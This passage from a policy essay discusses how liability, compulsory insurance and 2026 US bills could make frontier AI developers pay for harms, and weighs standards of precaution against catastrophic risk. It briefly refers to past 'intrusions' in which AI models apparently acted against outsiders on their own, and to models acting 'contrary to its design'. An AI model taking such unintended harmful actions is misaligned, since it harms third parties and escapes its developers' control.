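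A government regulator could collect the $10 billion when the developer released the model, based on the same estimate of risk, rather than wait for a warning. If it waited, officials would know more, and developers whose models never caused trouble would pay nothing. But by charging at release, the regulator would get the money even if no warning came or the developer later became insolvent.

### Compulsory insurance

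A law requiring developers to insure their models would collect money at release without a tax. Developers would pay premiums before anyone was hurt, and victims could claim from an insurer that was still in business. In a 2024 paper on lessons from nuclear power, Cristian Trout proposed making frontier developers strictly and exclusively liable for AI catastrophes and near misses up to a limit, with compulsory insurance for that amount. Trout expected insurers to study the risks, monitor developers and press for stricter rules, because they would lose money from accidents. Weil proposes that regulators base the required coverage on the greatest harm a system is likely to cause, which would require better methods of testing models than now exist.

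Insurers may not want to cover AI risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. They also could not cover the largest harms, because the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, have less than $1 trillion of capital between them and need it for hurricanes and earthquakes too.

A limit on cover also reduces the premium. If a policy pays at most $100 billion and the only danger is a 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, the insurer's expected payment is $100 million. The developer would therefore pay a fair premium of about 1% of the $10 billion expected loss. Weil objects for this reason to copying the Price-Anderson Act, which caps liability for nuclear accidents. He thinks a cap makes sense if liability is mainly meant to compensate people, but not if it is meant to make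 developers reduce a catastrophic risk. In his view, nuclear power can manage with a cap because regulators know how to make reactors safe, whereas nobody can yet write equivalent rules for frontier AI.

Compulsory insurance would still help with harms larger than an ordinary accident but smaller than a catastrophe. A $10 billion policy would have covered every family in the Character.AI example, and it would give the insurer a financial reason to inspect the developer's safeguards.

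### The liability bills of 2026

American politicians took up liability soon after the intrusions. Eastland reported in October that the Trump administration had embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety, and expected disputes over who would pay (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had by then introduced a bill to make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan followed with a draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

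The liability clause in the draft SAFE AI Act is part of a much broader bill. Its three sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline in November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), which announced the outline, emphasised civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Civil penalties normally go to the government, so they don't directly compensate victims. The later discussion draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues call this liability regime ambitious.

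That description fits the intrusions well, because the victims were outsiders and no developer had meant to attack them. It fits misuse less well, because if a criminal tells a model to attack a hospital and it does, a developer could argue that the model did what its user intended. The bill's other powers matter more for harms that nobody could pay for, because they would let the government block a model before it did any damage.

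The most detailed text on catastrophic harm is a model bill for American states, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). It would declare frontier development an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, and make developers strictly liable if a model causes any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths, or serious injury or illness in at least 500 people
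- major disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within a year

Under the bill, a developer could not escape liability by arguing that the model had acted autonomously or contrary to its design, or by making its customers sign contracts to cover the cost. Everyone who developed the model, including the maker of an earlier model it was based on, could be liable for the whole sum, which improves victims' chances of finding a company that can pay. But the bill doesn't require developers to carry insurance or hold reserves, and a disaster that kills a million people could still bankrupt all of them. It also imposes strict liability only once the harm is catastrophic, whereas Weil would charge developers for smaller harms while there was still time to change course.

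### What to require when nobody could pay

A developer may be unable to compensate people for a catastrophe, but a general ban on imposing any risk of harm that cannot be compensated would go too far. It would rule out driving, since death cannot be compensated and every driver imposes some chance of it on other people. A ban is easier to defend when the possible harm is enormous, the developer cannot show that its probability is very low, and people can live without the product while the ban lasts. The ban could end once the developer has that evidence.

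Another response is to rely more heavily on consent. Surgeons ask a patient's permission before a dangerous operation, and her permission matters more because no payment could make up for her death. For a risk to everyone, the nearest equivalent is a more demanding collective decision, such as a repeated two-thirds vote, though voters in one country could not accept the risk for people abroad.

Keating argues that harms too large to compensate call for stricter precaution. He defends two standards. The safety standard would eliminate significant risks of devastating injury, and the feasibility standard would reduce them as far as possible without putting the industry out of business. His examples include cotton dust, which gave textile workers an incurable lung disease. The injuries were severe and irreparable, and people could have avoided them by giving up cotton milling. So many workers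 were exposed for so long that some were certain to fall ill.

An AI catastrophe would be severe, irreparable and avoidable, but it is not certain to happen. This weakens the comparison with the cotton mills, which are unfair partly because making everyone else's clothes will damage the lungs of some identifiable workers. A developer could fairly say that its model will probably not cause harm on that scale. But when harm is certain, a society can learn from the first victims and tighten its rules, and insurers can set aside money for the rest, neither of which would be possible after a single disaster that killed everyone.

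The choice between Keating's two standards therefore depends on what could go wrong. For a model whose worst plausible failure is a few deaths from bad medical advice, the feasibility standard seems reasonable, since survivors and families could be compensated and a ban would deprive many people of useful advice. For a model with a significant chance of killing everyone, the same standard would let the developer keep imposing the risk because the industry could not survive otherwise. The safety standard is the better rule in that case, since even a badly damaged industry can recover.
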